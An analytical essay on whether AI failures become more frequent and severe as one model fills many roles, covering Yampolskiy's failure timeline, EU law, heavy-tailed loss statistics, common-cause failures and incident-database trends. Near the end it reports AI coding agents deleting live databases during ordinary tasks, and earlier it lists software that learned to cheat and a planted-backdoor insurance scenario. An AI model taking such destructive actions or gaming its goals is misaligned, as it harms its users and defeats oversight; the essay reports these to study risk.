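# Do AI failures become more severe as AI systems take on more roles?

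## What is the claim, and who has made it?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems sometimes stop working or do things that nobody wanted. Such failures have already caused harm outside the laboratory. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists examples including fabricated legal citations, medical misdiagnoses and financial losses. One prediction, made about a decade ago, is that such failures will become more frequent and more severe as AI systems grow more capable and take on more kinds of work.

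A faulty spam filter can lose people's mail, but the harm stays within e-mail because the filter does nothing else. If one AI model sorted the mail, wrote code for a bank, advised patients and answered calls to the police, a fault in that model could affect all four activities, perhaps on the same day. Each use is ordinary on its own. The BBC's *Police trial AI chatbot for non-emergency calls* reports that two British police forces have put a chatbot called Bobbi on trial to answer non-emergency questions. The UK government's *AI to slash 101 wait times and free vital police time* describes a model that works out why someone is calling 101, the non-emergency number, and redirects calls meant for other agencies. Those two services may well run on different models, and the worry applies only where the same model, or one close to it, is used for several activities at once.

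### Terms

A *failure* is an event in which an AI system does something other than what its developers or users intended, or stops working, without anyone intending that result. Engineers often use a stricter definition. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (Scott and Yampolskiy, 2019) adopts one from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, under which a system or component fails when it cannot perform its expected function for a set time under set conditions. That definition suits a spam filter, because its developers specify its function before selling it. Nobody can specify in advance everything that people will ask of a general-purpose chatbot, so its failures have to be judged against what its developers and users intended.

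The definition given here also excludes harms that someone intended. Scott and Yampolskiy count some of these as failures, such as censorship of social media in China, where software did exactly what its owners wanted, because many observers would call the effects harmful. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes misalignment, in which a system knowingly causes harm against its developers' intent, from mistakes, in which the harm depends on circumstances that the system had no information about, as when it jokes about death to a user who happens to be at a funeral. Both are failures under the definition used here, since no person wanted either outcome.

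An *incident* is a reported event in which an AI system played a part in harm or near-harm. The term includes deliberate misuse, such as a fraudster's fake video, which does not count as a failure. It excludes failures that nobody reports.

*Exposure* is how much people use a system, measured in queries, miles, decisions or hours of work. The *failure rate* is the number of failures divided by exposure. A car that crashes twice in a million miles has had more crashes than a car that crashes once in a hundred thousand miles, but its failure rate is one-fifth as high.

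*Severity* is the harm done by one failure. Under *Article 3* of the European Union's AI Act, an incident or malfunction is "serious" if it leads to a death, serious damage to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment.

A *role* is a kind of task that people rely on a system to do, such as triage, coding or dispatch. A *narrow system*, such as a spam filter, has one role. A *general system* is one AI model that people use for many unrelated roles.

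### Yampolskiy's argument

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016) made an early and explicit version of the prediction in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*. Roman Yampolskiy is a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. His co-author, "M. S. Spellchecker" of Microsoft, is apparently a joke about word-processing software.

They define an AI failure as a mistake produced by the intelligence that the system was supposed to exhibit, and they set aside accidents with ordinary software and factory robots, which go back decades. Some AI failures arise while the system is learning. In a much-repeated story, a vision system meant to recognise tanks learned to tell apart the backgrounds of the photographs instead. Others arise once the system is in use.

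"Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity: A Timeline of AI Failures" generalises from past cases that "An AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X." Software that writes jokes will sometimes not be funny, and AI doctors will misdiagnose some patients in ways that a human doctor would not. The paper acknowledges that this may seem trivial, and simple arithmetic shows why. If a system fails with probability *p* on each use, independently of the other uses, the chance of at least one failure in *n* uses is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For any *p* above zero, this approaches certainty as *n* grows. A system with a one-in-a-million chance of failing on each use has about a 63% chance of failing at least once in its first million uses. The generalisation is fairly safe, but it applies equally to excellent and dreadful systems and implies nothing about how often they fail or how severe the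 failures are.

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker then extend the argument from narrow systems to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that could perform well across all domains. They treat AGI as a superset of all narrow AIs, and so reason that it will show all of their failures, more complicated ones that arise when individual failures combine, and some new "superfailures". They write that "AGIs can make mistakes impacting everything" and conclude that failures will "increase in frequency and severity proportionate to AIs' capability".

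In the superset step, a general system that does everything narrow systems do will, by the first generalisation, at some point fail at each of those things, but it need not make the same errors, or as many. If a general model misfiles one message in ten thousand and the old filter misfiled one in a hundred, the model shares the filter's failures only in a very weak sense. Combined failures are the more substantial addition. An assistant that both reads patients' messages and keeps their records can misread a message and then enter the mistake in the record, where the next decision will be based on it. Two narrow systems could also do this if somebody connected them, but in a general system the two tasks are already connected.

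"Proportionate" must also be read loosely, to mean only that capability and severity rise together, because the authors give no unit for either. Their forecast also covers "malevolent" incidents planned by people, but their evidence excludes hacking and other intentional causes.

The paper makes two forecasts. The first is that failures will become steadily more severe as AI systems improve. The second is that severity will jump with superintelligence. Failures of narrow AI are about as critical as ordinary cybersecurity failures, which the paper classes as moderate, but a single failure of a superintelligent system could be a catastrophe with no chance of recovery. This second forecast relies on Yampolskiy's broader view that every security system eventually fails. Evidence from existing systems can test the first forecast but is much less relevant to the second.

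The superset argument has become easier to examine since 2016. Google DeepMind's researchers describe a clear trend in AI development away from systems for one task, such as the chess computer Deep Blue, and towards models such as GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 that handle translation, coding, mathematics and images. A weaker version of the argument applies whenever one model fills many roles, even if that model doesn't count as AGI.

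### The timeline of failures

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker supported their forecast with a list of sixteen failures.

| Years | Entries | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 1 | The General Problem Solver could not solve real-world problems |
| 1960–1981 | 0 | |
| 1982–1983 | 2 | Discovery software learned to cheat; an early-warning system falsely reported a nuclear attack |
| 1984–2009 | 0 | |
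| 2010–2013 | 3 | Trading software caused a stock-market "flash crash"; a voice assistant took "call me an ambulance" as a request for a nickname; image recognition saw objects in noise |
| 2014 | 0 | |
| 2015 | 4 | Unsuitable automatic e-mail replies; a factory robot killed a man; an image tagger labelled Black people as gorillas; a filter let adult content through |
| 2016 | 6 | Racially biased predictions of reoffending; game characters built unauthorised superweapons; a patrol robot hit a child; a Go program lost a game; a fatal self-driving car crash; an abusive Twitter chatbot |

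They included only the first occurrence of each kind of failure and excluded cases that turned out to have causes other than the system's intelligence. They wrote that the result has an "exponential trend". Ten of the sixteen entries do fall in the last two years, but the way they built the list could produce that trend on its own.

A list of firsts counts only new kinds of failure, so it would leave out the second fatal crash of a self-driving car. It grows whenever companies launch new kinds of products, even if each product fails less often every year, and it would not show a surge in repeated failures. It also doesn't account for how many AI systems were in use, so a reader cannot tell whether the systems became less reliable in 2015 or people had more of them.

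The number of failures listed also depends on who was looking and when. The original list drew on media reports, and the press covered AI far more in 2016 than in 1990. A later version, in Yampolskiy's Mind Matters article *AI Will Fail, Like Everything Else, Eventually* (2020), is a quarter longer, with twenty entries, but still stops in 2016. Three of the four additions date from 2015 or 2016, which raises the count for those two years from ten to thirteen without any new events. The slope of the curve is therefore weak evidence that failures became more frequent.

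The list is even weaker evidence on severity. It doesn't score harm, and its entries do not obviously get worse over time. The false nuclear alarm of 1983 probably had the worst potential outcome of the sixteen, while one of the 2016 entries is a lost board game. The two deaths on the list are from 2015 and 2016, but they appear so late partly because of how the entries were chosen. The list leaves out early deaths from industrial robots on the grounds that they had nothing to do with intelligence, yet it includes the 2015 death involving a factory robot. Scott and Yampolskiy mention a 2,500-pound robot that killed an operator in 1984, and including that case would put the first death near the start of the list.

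Yampolskiy and Spellchecker acknowledged some of these problems. They wrote that the list could grow almost without limit depending on what one counts, since in the most extreme reading any program with an "if statement" is a narrow AI and every bug in it is an AI failure. The timeline works well as a catalogue of the ways AI can go wrong, but it is very weak evidence of how often AI fails. Today's much larger incident collections are a better source for that.

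The forecast hardly changed in later versions. Yampolskiy, now the sole author, repeated it in *Predicting future AI failures from historic examples* (2018), published in the journal *Foresight*. He presented the work as a first attempt at a public data set of AI failures. The list had grown to several dozen cases by then, and Scott and Yampolskiy said a year later that it showed an exponential increase in both the frequency and severity of failures. Yampolskiy quoted the forecast again in *On Controllability of AI* (2020).

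### The idea in European law

A related idea is now part of the EU's AI Act, which places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk". Article 3 defines this as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable damage to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society at large. It must also be one that "can be propagated at scale across the value chain", which runs from the company that trains a model, through the firms that build products on it, to the people who use those products. A flaw in the model can therefore spread to every product built on it. The 2026 revision of the Act left this definition unchanged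 (Council of the European Union, 2026).

The preamble comes closer to Yampolskiy's forecast. *Recital 110* in the European Commission's text states that systemic risks "increase with model capabilities and model reach", and mentions the risk of a chain reaction that could affect an entire city or field of activity. Yampolskiy tied the growth of harm to what a system can do, and the legislators added how widely people use it.

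In practice the rules concentrate on dangers other than failures that spread across many roles. The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which sets out how providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) can meet their duties, lists "reach-dependent" and "compounding or cascading" among the features that contribute to a systemic risk. But the four risks that every signatory must assess are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The Code mentions unreliability ("lack of performance reliability") only as a possible source of risk. Signatories must also look for further risks and consider examples that include major accidents and threats to critical infrastructure. A failure that spreads across many roles could therefore qualify, although no entry in the Code deals with it directly.

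### Five claims in one

"More frequent and more severe" packs together several statements that need different evidence:

1. AI systems fail more times in total.
2. They fail more often per use, so the failure rate rises.
3. The typical failure does more harm.
4. The worst failures do more harm.
5. Roles that used to fail separately now fail together, a pattern related to what the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has called "correlated automation failure".

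Yampolskiy's "frequency" could mean the first or the second, and his "severity" could mean the third or the fourth. "Mistakes impacting everything" mostly fits the fifth.

Any of these can be true while another is false. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI systems have generally become more reliable, with fewer hallucinations (confident false statements), and companies have deployed them far more widely as a result. If the failure rate halves while use grows tenfold, the number of failures rises fivefold. Someone who counts failures and someone who tests models would then correctly report opposite trends.

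Typical and extreme harm can also have different causes. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) separate the risks of wide use from those of advanced capability in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the European Commission's research centre. Wide use spreads small harms, such as a slight political slant in the answers that millions of people receive. Röttger and colleagues think such harms are almost certainly occurring now, but that wide use alone could not plausibly cause a catastrophe. Advanced capability might cause one, though experts disagree on how likely that is.

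Experts also disagree about whether failures will become more severe. Google DeepMind's researchers expect harm from mistakes to grow as systems act more on their own, but they also expect more capable systems to make fewer mistakes, and they find severe harm from mistakes alone fairly implausible. This comes close to contradicting Yampolskiy's forecast, at least for failures in which the system does not "know" that it is doing harm. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, participants commented that severe harm could follow if people rely too much on under-tested systems and a large service breaks down, but also that better validation and engineering could reduce most harms to "minor or substantial".

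The fifth claim depends least on the others. Ten systems with one role each and one system with all ten roles can produce the same number of failed tasks in a year, with the same average harm, but only the shared system is likely to fail in all ten roles on the same afternoon. Figures on reach can't be used to tell whether that happens. Röttger and colleagues define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model, and their study excludes use in critical settings such as hospitals, infrastructure and finance. By their measure, a model that a few hundred staff use for ambulance dispatch, hospital triage and power-grid maintenance has almost no reach compared with a homework helper with a hundred million users, even though it has three roles that could fail together and the homework helper has only one.

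## What must be true for harm to grow as a system takes on more roles?

The expected harm from an AI system in a year is a sum over its roles:

expected harm = Σ (exposure × failure rate × mean severity)

Suppose people ask a chatbot a million questions a year, it fails on one in a thousand, and the average failure costs someone $50. The expected annual harm is 1,000,000 × 0.001 × $50 = $50,000. A few years later, use has risen 100-fold and the failure rate has fallen tenfold. The chatbot now fails 10,000 times a year instead of 1,000, and if the average failure still costs $50, the expected annual harm is $500,000. To hold it at $50,000, the failure rate would have had to fall 100-fold, matching the growth in use.

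Insurers therefore need to know about exposure. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI systems that act with little human oversight, argues that premiums should be based on how much a customer uses AI as well as on its revenue or headcount.

The total harm an AI system does is the sum of the harm it does in each role. The harm from a new role cannot be negative, so the total will rise with every role unless the system's failures elsewhere become rarer or milder. Overall harm can still fall, because somebody usually did the work before and made mistakes too. If a hospital's old triage method went wrong in two cases per thousand and an AI model goes wrong in one, switching to the model increases the harm done by AI but halves the harm that triage errors do to patients. A database of AI incidents would miss that reduction because it wouldn't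 include the old method's mistakes.

### Average severity depends on the mix of roles

The average failure can become much worse even if the system doesn't change. Suppose a model fails on one task in a thousand, whatever the task. Students ask it a million homework questions a year, and each failure wastes $1 of someone's time. A hospital then starts using the same model for 10,000 triage decisions a year, where each failure costs $10,000. The average cost of a failure rises from $1 to $100.

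| Use of the model | Failures a year | Total harm | Mean harm per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homework only | 1,000 | $1,000 | $1 |
| Homework and triage | 1,010 | $101,000 | $100 |
| Ten times as much homework, same triage | 10,010 | $110,000 | $11 |

Adding triage raises the number of failures by 1% and the mean severity 100-fold. The mean rises because the mix of failures has changed, which is called a composition effect. The median failure still costs $1, so whether "the typical failure does more harm" depends on whether "typical" refers to the mean or the median. To bring total harm back to $1,000, the developers would have to cut the failure rate about 100-fold.

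In the last row of the table, by contrast, homework use grows tenfold and mean severity drops from $100 to $11, yet total harm rises. Mean severity is therefore a poor measure of whether AI is doing more damage, unless calculated separately for each role.

Trout and colleagues describe a sequence of cases that could reflect a composition effect. In 2022 the notable case was an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy. In 2025 Google faced a lawsuit over an AI search feature that allegedly made up claims about a solar company, Wolf River Electric, and cost it contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Wrongful-death suits have followed. Trout and colleagues think the upper limit on the loss from one incident is rising because people use AI for more consequential things. They may well be right, but the largest failure also tends to be larger when there are more failures, and a few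 prominent lawsuits can't rule out that explanation.

### The largest failure grows with the number of failures

How quickly the severity of the worst failure grows with the number of failures depends on the tail of the severity distribution, meaning how fast the probability of a failure drops as its severity rises. If severity has an exponential distribution, the tail is thin, and going from 1,000 failures to 10,000 raises the expected severity of the worst one by only about 31%.

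In a heavy-tailed distribution, rare and very large events account for much of the total. The standard example is the Pareto distribution, in which the probability that a failure's severity exceeds *x* is

P(severity > *x*) = (*x*/*m*)^(−α)

where *m* is the smallest possible severity and α is the tail index. A lower α means a heavier tail. With α = 1.5, failures that exceed ten times a given severity are about 32 times rarer than failures that exceed the severity itself.

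Among *n* failures, the expected number with severity above *x* is *n*(*x*/*m*)^(−α). The largest failure tends to be near the severity at which this number equals one, which is *m* × *n*^(1/α). When α is above 1, the expected severity of the largest failure is roughly this figure times a constant, which cancels when we compare different values of *n*. For α = 1.5, ten times as many failures make the expected severity of the largest about 10^(1/1.5), or 4.6, times as high.

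The chatbot whose use rose 100-fold while its failure rate fell tenfold has ten times as many failures. Its worst failure is therefore about 4.6 times as bad as before, although each failure is no more likely to be severe. Its total harm grows more, by a factor of ten. If α is 1 or less, the Pareto distribution has no finite mean, and the largest event can make up a large share of the total no matter how many events there are.

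An index of 1.5 is within the range estimated for failures of engineered systems. *Not Normal*, a paper on errors in scientific measurement, collects estimates of about 1.5 to 2 for electrical grid failures, 0.6 to 1.3 for spacecraft failures and 0.7 for nuclear accidents. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026) fits a power law to the sizes of cyber incidents, measured by a weighted count of victims, with an index of 0.74 as defined here. At that index, an incident ten times larger is only about five and a half times rarer.

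Adding a role can also greatly change the worst failures while barely changing the total number, because the role with the heaviest tail produces most of the extreme failures. Suppose 99% of a model's failures happen in customer service, with α = 3, and 1% happen in power-grid maintenance, with α = 1.5, and that every failure costs at least $1,000. Grid maintenance will then produce more than 99% of the failures that cost over $1 million.

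This reasoning has two limits. The first is that harm may have a ceiling. A homework helper, for example, can ruin an essay but probably can't cause damage across a city. If failures in some role cost between $1,000 and $1 million, and α is 1.5, *m* × *n*^(1/α) reaches the ceiling at about 32,000 failures. After that, more failures make million-dollar losses more common but no larger.

The other is that α is hard to estimate. *Large and Moderate Deviations for Conservative Tail-Index Estimation* (2026) warns that errors in the index can have a large effect on extrapolated probabilities. The most common method, the Hill estimator, uses only the largest observations. With 20 of them and a true α of 1.5, its standard error is about 0.34. Suppose an analyst extrapolates from the loss that one failure in a hundred exceeds to the loss that one in a million exceeds. The first loss must be multiplied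 by 10^(4/α), which is about 170 if α is 1.8, 460 if it is 1.5 and 2,150 if it is 1.2. Estimates of 1.2 and 1.8 are both within one standard error of the true value, but the loss calculated from 1.2 is about 13 times the loss calculated from 1.8.

### Nuclear accidents became rarer, but the tail stayed heavy

Nuclear power has a longer accident record than AI, and researchers have estimated what each event cost. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2017), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, analysed 175 accidents and incidents. They calculated a failure rate, in the sense used here, by dividing the number of events that cost more than $20 million by the number of reactors in operation. The rate fell from the 1970s, dropped markedly after the Chernobyl accident of 1986, and then settled at about 0.003 events per reactor per year, or just over one a year worldwide. The median cost of an event also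 fell by a factor of about 3.5 after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

By either measure, the industry had become safer. But the costs of events after Three Mile Island fit a Pareto distribution with an index of only 0.5 to 0.6, and Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost nearly five times as much as the other 173 events combined.

With an index below 1, the expected cost is infinite unless there is a ceiling, so any estimate depends heavily on the ceiling chosen. In their preprint, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015) estimated average losses of about $1.5 billion a year, with a standard deviation of $8 billion, if no accident could cost more than Fukushima. When they allowed for an accident ten times as costly, the average rose to about $5.5 billion. Most of the expected cost in the second estimate comes from accidents larger than any that have happened.

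Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2016), in the summary *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power*, described accidents as "decreasing in frequency, but increasing in severity". The evidence for the decrease in frequency is stronger than the evidence for the increase in severity. They thought it plausible that the industry reported more of its smaller events after Three Mile Island, which would lower the median cost without improving safety. The apparently heavier tail of the cost distribution after 1980 also depends on very few accidents. The preprint compared 44 events from before 1980 with 59 from after. Under the distribution fitted to the later period, fewer than 1% of events cost more than $100 billion, so even if the tail had been just as heavy before 1980, there would have been about a two-in-three chance that none of the first 44 events cost that much.

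Other researchers agree that the tail is heavy, although their data overlap. Hofert and Wüthrich, in *Statistical Review of Nuclear Power Accidents*, also concluded that the severities should be modeled with an infinite mean, but they got their loss database from Sovacool. Pazsit and Avdic (2026), in *Search for Scaling Laws in Nuclear and Radiological Events*, used the ETH Zurich database of nuclear events and one other database, and found that severities may follow a power law.

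Expected harm can be low even when the distribution of harm has a heavy tail. In *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018) studied near-misses at American plants and estimated that the frequency of core damage fell about 100-fold after Three Mile Island. They also multiplied frequency by severity. One core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years, at an average cost of $100 billion, comes to $10 million per reactor per year, or about 0.1 cents per kilowatt-hour. That is several times less than the external costs of fossil fuels, though Wheatley and colleagues still describe the nuclear risk as heavy-tailed.

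The failure rate and median severity of AI accidents can both fall even if a few accidents do more harm than all the others combined, so neither measure is enough to tell whether the worst failures are getting worse.

### Nobody has fitted a severity distribution to AI harm

No one appears to have published a distribution fitted to the severity of real-world harm from AI incidents. It is therefore unknown whether the severity of AI failures follows a Pareto distribution and, if it does, what the tail index is.

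The main obstacle is that incident databases rarely quantify harm. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) uses 1,498 incidents from a tracker run by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The tracker grades severity on an ordered scale, so researchers can rank incidents but can't work out how many minor ones equal a severe one. The paper measures how unevenly the grades are spread across incidents, not the distribution of losses. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) assigns numerical weights to incidents with autonomous vehicles, but 96% of them were negligible or minor and only three were "substantial", which is far too few to estimate the tail of the harm distribution.

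*RiskNet* (2026) groups news reports into about 54,000 AI incidents, fits a power law to the number of reports per incident, and finds a heavy tail. The number of reports reflects publicity rather than severity, since a rude chatbot can easily get more coverage than a fatal misdiagnosis.

The closest thing to a fitted severity distribution comes from a laboratory test, *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026), which put 10,000 factual questions to 21 open-weight language models. Other language models scored each answer from 0 (correct) to 4 (a confident fabrication), and human raters checked a sample. For 17 of the 21 models, the frequency of wrong answers fell more slowly as the score rose than it would in an exponential distribution, but a pure power law was not the best fit for any of them. Because the scale stops at 4, the scores can't show how far the tail extends. They also measure how wrong an answer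 is, which may have little to do with the harm it causes.

Wang found that models with the same error rate can differ in how severe their errors are. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both had an error rate of 58.6%, but the fitted slopes imply that errors two points higher on the severity scale are about 20 times rarer for DeepSeek and about 175 times rarer for Ministral. These slopes are fragile, since they agree only weakly with a simpler measure of how many errors are severe. Wang also tried to predict the number of severe errors on hard questions from the errors on easy ones, and the prediction was too low for 17 of the 21 models.

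People who model AI risk lack loss data, so they have to use substitutes. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) proposes starting from a similar activity without AI, such as mechanical picking in a warehouse, and adding a small probability of an extreme failure drawn from a heavy-tailed distribution. Experts choose that probability and how heavy the tail is, so the method assumes a heavy tail and can't provide evidence that AI losses have one. Trout and colleagues write only that the losses from AI agents "could become heavy-tailed".

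### When roles fail together

The reasoning so far treats failures as separate events, but a single fault can make several roles fail at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Such failures can greatly increase the probability of extreme harm.

If ten roles each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year, and the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail in the same year is 0.01^10, or 10^−20, which is effectively zero.

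Reliability engineers often use the beta-factor model, introduced by Fleming, for parts that might fail together. The model splits each part's failure rate into independent failures and common-cause events that disable the whole group, with β as the common-cause share. According to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), it is still the default model in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers the safety of electronic control systems. If β is 0.1, a tenth of each role's 1% risk comes from one shared fault. That fault has a 0.1% chance of occurring each year, and all ten roles fail when it does.

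| Outcome in one year | Independent roles | A tenth of the risk shared |
|---|---|---|
| No role fails | 90.4% | 91.3% |
| One role fails | 9.1% | 8.3% |
| Two to nine roles fail | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| All ten fail | 10^−20 | 0.1% |
| Expected number of failed roles | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The chance of total failure rises from 10^−20 to about one in a thousand, while the expected number of failed roles stays at 0.1. A year without any failure becomes slightly more likely, because the shared fault makes roles fail in the same year instead of in different years. Someone who looked only at the average number of failures, or at how often anything went wrong, would see no reason to worry about sharing.

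The right value of β for AI is an open question. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022) uses a scoring table for digital control systems in nuclear plants that gives values from about 0.001 to 0.3. Even the lowest of these would put the chance of all ten roles failing at one in 100,000. But the table is meant for plant equipment, and for ten roles on one AI model, β must depend on the kind of fault. An outage at the company that runs the model stops all ten, whereas a misread drug name may affect only triage. A bad update could also be a shared fault. Trout and colleagues point out that employees can fall for scams as AI agents do, but nobody updates all the employees at the same moment.

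The beta-factor model is also crude, because under it a shared fault hits either every role or none. Suppose instead that the fault occurs with a probability of 0.2% a year and gives each role an even chance of failing. It still accounts for a tenth of each role's risk, but the chance that all ten fail drops from one in a thousand to about two in a million. The chance that at least five fail is still slightly over one in a thousand. Engineers have finer models for such cases, such as the alpha-factor model (unrelated to the tail index), which specifies what fraction of failures involve one component, two components, and so on. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) notes that engineers generally have very little information about those fractions, even when they know a component's overall failure rate well.

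A larger tail matters even if the average loss stays the same, because someone must be able to pay for the losses in a bad year. Trout and colleagues explain that, for the same expected loss, insurers must hold much more capital when losses vary more. Gen Re's *Risk You Can Price, Uncertainty You Cannot* describes a scenario in which one hidden backdoor affects 4,000 insurance policies with a limit of $2 million each. A planted backdoor is misuse rather than failure, but an accidental fault affecting the same policies would produce the same maximum loss. The reinsurer can calculate that its clients could lose at most $8 billion, but it cannot estimate the probability because no such event appears in any insurer's records.

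A shared fault also raises expected harm when roles back each other up. If the police chatbot for non-emergency questions breaks down, people can ring 101, and the harm is small as long as the system that sorts those calls is working. If both run on the same model and it fails, people lose both the chatbot and its backup. In the ten-role example, suppose each failed role costs $1 million on its own. Expected harm is then $100,000 a year, with or without the shared fault. But if the failure of all ten costs $1 billion, because nothing is left to fall back on, the shared fault raises expected harm to about $1.1 million a year. If failures were independent, the $1 billion loss would add a negligible amount to expected harm, because all ten would almost never fail together.

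Failures in several roles at once can also do less harm than the same failures would do separately, because engineers can fix a shared fault in every role with one repair. Ten separate faults would need ten diagnoses and ten repairs. Whether failing together does more or less harm overall depends on whether people kept another way of doing the work.

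## Are AI failures becoming more frequent and more serious?

Reports of AI incidents are rising quickly. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, has 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The yearly figure stayed below 100 until 2022.

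As with the 2016 timeline, the 55% increase in one year could reflect wider use of AI or closer press attention rather than a higher failure rate. Criminals may also have found new uses for AI. The totals don't show how much each of these contributed, so it helps to know how events are counted.

### How an event gets into a database

Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database. Human editors check that AI played a large enough part in it, and merge news stories about the same event into one entry. A failure that no journalist covers rarely gets in. Stanford HAI notes that the collection leans towards English-language media and conspicuous cases. Daniel Atherton, one of the editors, attributes part of the rise to closer media scrutiny of AI (Booth, 2026, *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*).

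The editors' work also affects the numbers. *AI Incident Roundup* listed 101 new entries in the AI Incident Database for August to October 2025 (Atherton, 2025). The next roundup listed 108 (Atherton, 2026), followed by 109 for February to April 2026 and 148 for May to July. By mid-November, the database's numbering had reached 1828, which implies about 210 more entries in three and a half months. Over a year, the pace therefore rose from about 34 new entries a month to about 60.

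Many of those entries describe old events. Of the 148 added between May and July 2026, only 56 have dates in those three months, and a few go back to 2020. One cluster comes from Kosovo, where Atherton noticed reports of AI-generated election videos and then went back through earlier local coverage. Atherton warns against using such clusters to measure how often harm occurs. Yearly counts go by the date of the incident, so late additions raise the totals for past years. About 40 of the 148 happened in 2025, so the 2025 total of 362 will probably keep growing.

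The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a larger and more automated collection. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how software first groups news articles about the same event. For events that involve AI, language models then label each article as an incident, a hazard (an event that could plausibly lead to harm) or unrelated news, and the event takes the most common label among its articles. The monitor recorded 435 incidents in January 2026, its highest monthly figure up to then, compared with a six-month average of 326.

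Automation also distorts the counts. The software stops adding articles to an event after four days, and a later article will probably become a separate event, so a long scandal can count more than once. The OECD changed its method in November 2024 and has been relabelling older cases since, so comparisons across that date are risky. Its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* also counts warnings as hazards. Entries from September 2026 include remarks by China's minister of state security about foreign spies using AI, and a call by the heads of AI companies to slow down development. The total of about 17,600 incidents and hazards at that time therefore includes many events in which nothing had gone wrong.

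The OECD has tried to correct for the growth in coverage by dividing incidents by all AI-related events in the news. The OECD's website reports that this share has fallen, while its conference presentation *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026) describes it as stable. Either way, news about AI harm has not grown faster than news about AI in general, which is a good reason not to treat the raw totals as a sign of growing danger. But the share isn't a failure rate, because its denominator includes product launches, company results and political speeches. If newspapers wrote twice as much about AI companies' stock prices, the share of incidents would fall even if no system had become safer.

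Stanford's AI Index and the consultancy McKinsey surveyed business leaders, so their figures do not depend on press coverage. Stanford HAI reports that the share of organisations that said they had experienced AI incidents was 8% in both 2024 and 2025. Among those organisations, the proportion with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%, while the proportion with one or two fell from 42% to 29%. This may mean that affected companies had more incidents each, although the remaining group, which would include any company with more than five, shrank from 28% to 21%, and this breakdown covers only the small subset of respondents that reported incidents. The companies had probably also expanded their use of AI between the two surveys.

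### Misuse accounts for much of the rise

The AI Incident Tracker, run by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), uses language models to sort the entries in the AI Incident Database by cause, type and severity. MIT classes about half of the incidents as intentional. It found that the intentional share and the share involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation both rose every year between 2021 and 2025. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of reported incidents. Booth used the same classification and found that reports of malicious use had increased eightfold since 2022.

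Atherton's groupings for May to July 2026 look similar. Scams, political influence operations, synthetic sexual images and other misuse of people's identity or likeness make up 76 of the 148 entries. Errors in legal filings and other formal records account for 19, and 18 involve robots, driverless vehicles and other systems in the physical world.

Such cases become more common as video generators improve, so they connect capability with harm. But they are misuse, so they don't support a forecast about AI failures.

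The category closest to failure in the MIT data is "lack of capability or robustness". Its share of incidents fell between 2021 and 2025, but the number of such incidents could still have risen if the total grew. For example, if the category made up 40% of 90 incidents in one year and 20% of 362 a few years later, its share would have halved while the number doubled from 36 to about 72.

Some recent failures are of a kind that hardly existed a few years ago. Atherton's roundup for February to April 2026 includes seven cases in which AI agents, which carry out computer tasks with little supervision, went wrong during ordinary work. An agent running on Claude Code reportedly deleted the live database of the training site DataTalks.Club, along with its snapshots. Another, built into the code editor Cursor, reportedly deleted a company's live database while working on a task in its test environment.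 A third was reportedly implicated in a 13-hour outage of an Amazon cloud service in mainland China. Older chatbots made mistakes about databases but had no permission to delete them. Seven cases can't establish a trend in severity, but they fit the composition effect described earlier, in which average harm rises because people give AI more consequential work.

### Severity ratings are too noisy to show a trend

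The MIT tracker's interactive chart lets users pick out incidents rated severe or catastrophic. MIT's written list of trends for 2021 to 2025 covers causes, types of risk and types of system, but not severity. There are good reasons to be cautious about inferring a severity trend from the chart.

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) tested how closely experts agree when grading the severity of AI incidents. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research separately read reports on ten incidents and rated the severity of ten types of harm in each, giving 100 pairs of ratings. MIT measured their agreement with weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The score for severity was 0.31, conventionally called "fair". The reviewers agreed more closely, at 0.56, on which risk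 level of the EU's AI Act applied to each incident.

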